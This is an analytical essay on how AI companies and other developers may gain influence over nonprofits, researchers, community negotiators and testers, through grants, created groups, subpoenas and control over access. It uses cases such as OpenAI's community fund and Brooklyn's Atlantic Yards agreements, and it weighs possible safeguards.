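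Suppose a privacy group demands that a chatbot company delete conversations after 30 days, when the law already requires deletion after 180. If the group settles for 60 days, it has probably just compromised. If it settles for 170 days and praises the company, it has gained almost nothing, and a $300,000 grant from the company the month before could plausibly explain why it agreed. The grant wouldn't prove capture, because the group might have had no leverage. The evidence for capture would be much stronger if similar groups without grants had refused the same deal.

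The test can give false alarms, since bargainers often open with demands they don't expect to win. Common Sense Media dropped damages from its ballot measure when it joined with OpenAI, but that alone could be an ordinary compromise. The test can also miss early capture, where a group softens its demands before announcing them.

### Grants to nonprofits

OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for community groups in July 2025. At the time, two attorneys general were still reviewing its restructuring, and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits, was urging them to demand more. OpenAI's *A $50 million fund to build with communities* listed community organising among the work the fund would support. That December, the OpenAI Foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 groups, an average of about $195,000 each, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

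One of the recipients, a network of faith and community organisers called PICO California, belonged to the coalition. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that PICO received $450,000 with no limits on its advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities. PICO planned to stay in the coalition and keep pressing the foundation to give more. The following May, the coalition asked California's attorney general to revisit the restructuring. The grant was a possible route of influence, but there is no sign that PICO or the coalition changed its position.

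Influence over groups that hoped for a grant is harder to detect. *Committing to communities* (2026) reports that the foundation committed another $50 million for 2026 and took applications until 15 July. A charity deciding that spring whether to sign a critical letter might also have been preparing its application. If it didn't sign, outsiders would probably never find out why. Such influence would be cheap for OpenAI, since $50 million is about 0.04% of the foundation's $130 billion stake in the company.

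The best evidence on corporate grants comes from outside AI. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) compared grants from companies' foundations with the comments that companies and nonprofits sent to US regulators between 2003 and 2016. According to a summary by the business school Chicago Booth, a recent grant of at least $5,000 made a nonprofit 76% more likely to comment on a rule that its donor had also commented on, so a 1% chance of commenting would rise to about 1.8%. The nonprofits' comments also tended to resemble their donors'. When both commented, regulators' discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment.

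The grants may not have changed anyone's mind. In an earlier version of the paper, Bertrand and colleagues (2020) explain that grants could distort policy just by giving nonprofits more money to work with. Suppose 20 charities care about a rule. Ten agree with the company, ten disagree, and half of each group can afford to comment, so regulators hear from five on each side. If the company funds all ten that agree with it, regulators hear from ten supporters and five opponents, even though every comment is sincere.

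### Grants to researchers

AI companies also fund many of the academics who study them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2020 paper by Abdalla and Abdalla, which found that a large majority of the computer science faculty it examined had at some point worked for or received money from a big technology company. It also criticises a policy article by 17 authors, five of whom, including Meta's vice-president of AI research, had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. A legislator who knew about those ties might have read the article's advice on regulation differently.

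Research funded by big technology companies is also becoming more influential. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) examined about 49,800 AI papers and found that other researchers increasingly preferred to cite company-funded work, even as its share of papers at top conferences fell. Citation counts can't establish whether the money biased the results, since companies may fund better researchers or give them more computing power. But a company can affect which questions get answered without biasing any results, for example by funding work on how to make chatbots more polite and none on whether they should replace teachers.

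### The groups that signed for Brooklyn

A company has even more influence if it helps create the group it negotiates with. In December 2003 the builder Forest City Ratner announced plans for Atlantic Yards, a basketball arena and housing complex in Brooklyn. It invited community groups to negotiate, and eight signed a community benefits agreement in June 2005. *The Role of Community Benefit Agreements* (Been, Levine and colleagues, 2010) reports that groups already opposing the arena took no part, though people disagree about whether the builder excluded them or they refused.

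One signatory, Brooklyn United for Innovative Local Development (BUILD), had formed only in 2004, with the builder's encouragement. Its chief operating officer said in a radio interview that the builder didn't fund it. Opponents then found a tax filing in which BUILD reported $5 million from the builder. BUILD's lawyer told The New York Sun that the figure was a projection made without consulting the builder. But the builder soon confirmed that it had paid BUILD $100,000, plus at least $38,000 to distribute its promotional newspaper. The builder was also giving BUILD free rent and paying for a public relations agency, according to Bernstein's *"Independent" Group Admits Getting Cash From Ratner*.

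The builder's project manager, James Stuckey, defended the payments in The Brooklyn Paper's *Ratner exec admits funding supporters*, arguing that the company had to help fund the programmes it had promised. This is a reasonable defence of paying a group to run a job-training course after a deal is signed, but a poor one of helping to set up the group that negotiates the deal, or of hiding the payments.

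The housing group ACORN had a longer record of its own, but its agreement with the builder required it to take "reasonable steps to publicly support the Project". In 2008, when ACORN was in financial trouble, the builder gave it $500,000 and lent it $1 million at 2% interest, according to Atlantic Yards Report (2008), a blog by the journalist Norman Oder. For ACORN's leaders, complaining that the housing was late would then have meant criticising the company that had rescued their organisation.

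BUILD had made hardly any earlier demands against which to compare the deal, which is a warning sign. A 2001 agreement for a development next to the Staples Center in Los Angeles is a better comparison. A coalition of 29 community groups and five unions negotiated it, and the groups refused to take the builder's money. Because the city's redevelopment agency wrote the terms into its contract with the builder, both the city and the groups could enforce them.

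In Brooklyn, only the signatories could enforce the agreement. According to City Limits, a New York news site, the builder promised to fund an independent monitor but never hired one. Only the monitor could have imposed penalties. By 2022 most of the eight groups were defunct or dormant, and builders hadn't started about half of the planned buildings. Ten people who had taken BUILD's training course sued, alleging it was a sham, and settled for more than $300,000.

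Not all of this was due to capture. The 2008 recession delayed the housing, and New York State had taken over approval of the project, so local bodies did not hold their usual votes. One signatory argued in Atlantic Yards Report (2006) that none of the groups could have stopped the project. If so, the groups may have been right to take what they could get. But the builder still benefited, because it could tell officials that the community supported the arena.

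### Membership without results

A company can also benefit from a group's name without paying for it. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and its members include charities and academics. When the digital rights group Access Now joined, it wrote in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights.

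Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, after about a year as a member. Its resignation letter said it had not found that the partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies", or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, while other members held radically different views. An organisation that needs agreement among its members is unlikely to recommend banning something that some of them sell.

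Access Now looks more like a group that failed to influence the companies than one that was captured by them. The group kept its position, called the experience a good chance to learn, and left when it decided it could do more elsewhere. A group that stayed for ten years on the same terms would have lent its name to the companies for much longer, and might have found it harder to admit it had wasted the time.

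### Subpoenas to critics

In 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to several of its nonprofit critics. That August, a sheriff's deputy served one at the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin says OpenAI demanded all his private communications about SB 53, the California bill on AI safety frameworks, which Encode supported (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #15*). *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes a similar visit to the home of Tyler Johnston, the only employee of the Midas Project, a watchdog that had published a long report on OpenAI.

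OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that the company was trying to intimidate anyone. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he said that Encode had taken Musk's side early in the case, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He also said that having a sheriff deliver a subpoena was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only submitted comments on it.

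Kwon's explanation is plausible for the questions about Musk's money, since a company can reasonably ask whether a rival is funding a campaign against it. It is much less plausible as a reason to seek Calvin's messages about SB 53, a bill that had nothing to do with Musk's claims. Particle News, summarising other reports, counted at least seven nonprofits that received subpoenas, six of which had taken no part in the lawsuit. The groups it names denied that Musk had funded them.

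Whatever OpenAI intended, the costs were very unequal. If answering a subpoena took $40,000 of a lawyer's time, a watchdog with a yearly budget of $200,000 would lose a fifth of it, while OpenAI would hardly notice its own bill. Some of the groups also reported that insurers had refused to cover them. Carpenter and Moss include threats of legal retaliation among the ways to capture a regulator who would otherwise serve the public. These threats didn't capture Encode, which kept supporting SB 53 until it became law. But it would be harder to detect their effect on a small group that quietly chose an easier target.

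### Influence without payment or threats

People who work with a company for years can also come to share its views. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president against trying to abolish the new federal railway commission. He predicted that the commission would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Carpenter and Moss caution that scholars often quote this letter as proof of capture, when it only shows what one person with a stake in the matter expected.

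Confidentiality can help a company gain influence over those who bargain with it. Suppose a union official meets an AI developer every month under an agreement not to repeat what she hears. She can discuss the company's plans in detail with its managers, but not with the members whose jobs are at risk. After a year she has heard the company's reasons a dozen times and has never heard her members' objections to the plans, so she may sincerely conclude that the plans are sensible.

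A developer that controls the agenda gains influence differently, by changing what a bargainer can achieve. If a developer will discuss labels on AI-generated images but not whether to release its next model, an advocacy group can get results only on labels. The group may then hire experts on labels and tell its donors about the labels it has won. Within a few years, it could be working only on labels, even though nobody asked it to drop the issue of releases.

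A developer also gains influence when outside testers fear losing access to its models. If a tester values future access at $1 million and thinks a harsh report carries a 20% risk of ending it, publishing the report has an expected cost of $200,000, even if the developer has never made a threat. METR criticised Anthropic's redactions despite this risk.

### Is it better to refuse?

A bargainer that refused all money and access would avoid these pressures but might know very little. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies control the data that scientists need to study their products, as well as much of the funding. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot makes lonely teenagers lonelier can learn a lot more from a million real conversations, which only the company has, than from a survey of 200 users.

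*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) adds that having a conflict of interest doesn't mean acting on it, and lists access to large datasets and expensive material among the legitimate reasons to work with companies. This is a good argument for letting researchers and testers work with AI developers, since testers need access to the model. It is less convincing for a group that negotiates on other people's behalf. A community group doesn't need the developer's money to say what its neighbours want, and if it needs an engineer's advice, it could pay for it with money from elsewhere.

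### Which safeguards help?

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt, and it helps most if it comes before a decision. Bertrand and colleagues note that corporate grants to nonprofits are legal but hard to trace, so regulators may mistake a grantee's comments for independent ones. If every commenter had to list its recent corporate donors, regulators could judge its independence for themselves. But disclosure doesn't undo the influence. The payments to BUILD became public in 2005, after the groups had signed their agreement, and the state still approved Atlantic Yards the following year.

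Pooling companies' money makes it harder for one company to punish a critic. Clothing brands that signed the Bangladesh Accord had to help fund it, but the unions that signed it still took two of them to arbitration. A law could go further by charging every large AI developer a fee. If the fee were 0.01% of revenue, a developer with sales of $20 billion would pay $2 million a year towards testers or community negotiators it had not chosen. The government would then control the money, so the fund would need protection from ministers as well.

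A right to publish has already been useful. Because METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted important evidence, readers knew how much to discount METR's findings. This right is more useful when the tester also has a fixed term. If the tester in the earlier example had guaranteed access for three years, a harsh report in the first year would not put that access at risk until renewal. Members of Meta's Oversight Board already have this kind of protection, but there is less direct evidence for it in AI testing.

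Bargainers may most need lawyers who work only for them during the negotiation. When a shopping centre developer negotiated with a community task force in the Bronx in 2006, some members complained that they had no legal help and too little time. Been and colleagues report that three members signed and at least seven reportedly refused. The agreement included $75,000 for legal fees to enforce it, but that money could not help members negotiate better terms before the signing.

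In 2014 a different coalition, BrooklynSpeaks, settled with the state and Forest City Ratner over the same Brooklyn project, which allows a fairly direct comparison. The coalition announced the settlement in *Community groups and local residents reach historic accord with New York State* (2014). WilmerHale, a large law firm, also published the settlement as its own news, so it apparently helped the coalition.

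| Subject | 2005 agreement | 2014 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiators | Groups the builder had invited, some with its money | Existing critics of the project and local residents |
| Affordable housing | Half of the homes, if subsidies allowed | 2,250 homes, ten years sooner than previously agreed |
| Penalties | Only through a monitor the builder never hired | Fines for missing the deadlines |
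| Oversight | The same missing monitor | A state body, with some members chosen by local officials |

The lawyers weren't solely responsible for the better terms, since by 2014 the builder was also under pressure over years of broken promises. Those terms also didn't guarantee that the housing would be built. The state failed to convene the oversight body every quarter as required, according to BrooklynSpeaks' *Atlantic Yards*. By June 2025, more than 870 of the affordable homes were still unbuilt, and local politicians were urging the state to enforce the fines (BrooklynSpeaks, 2025).
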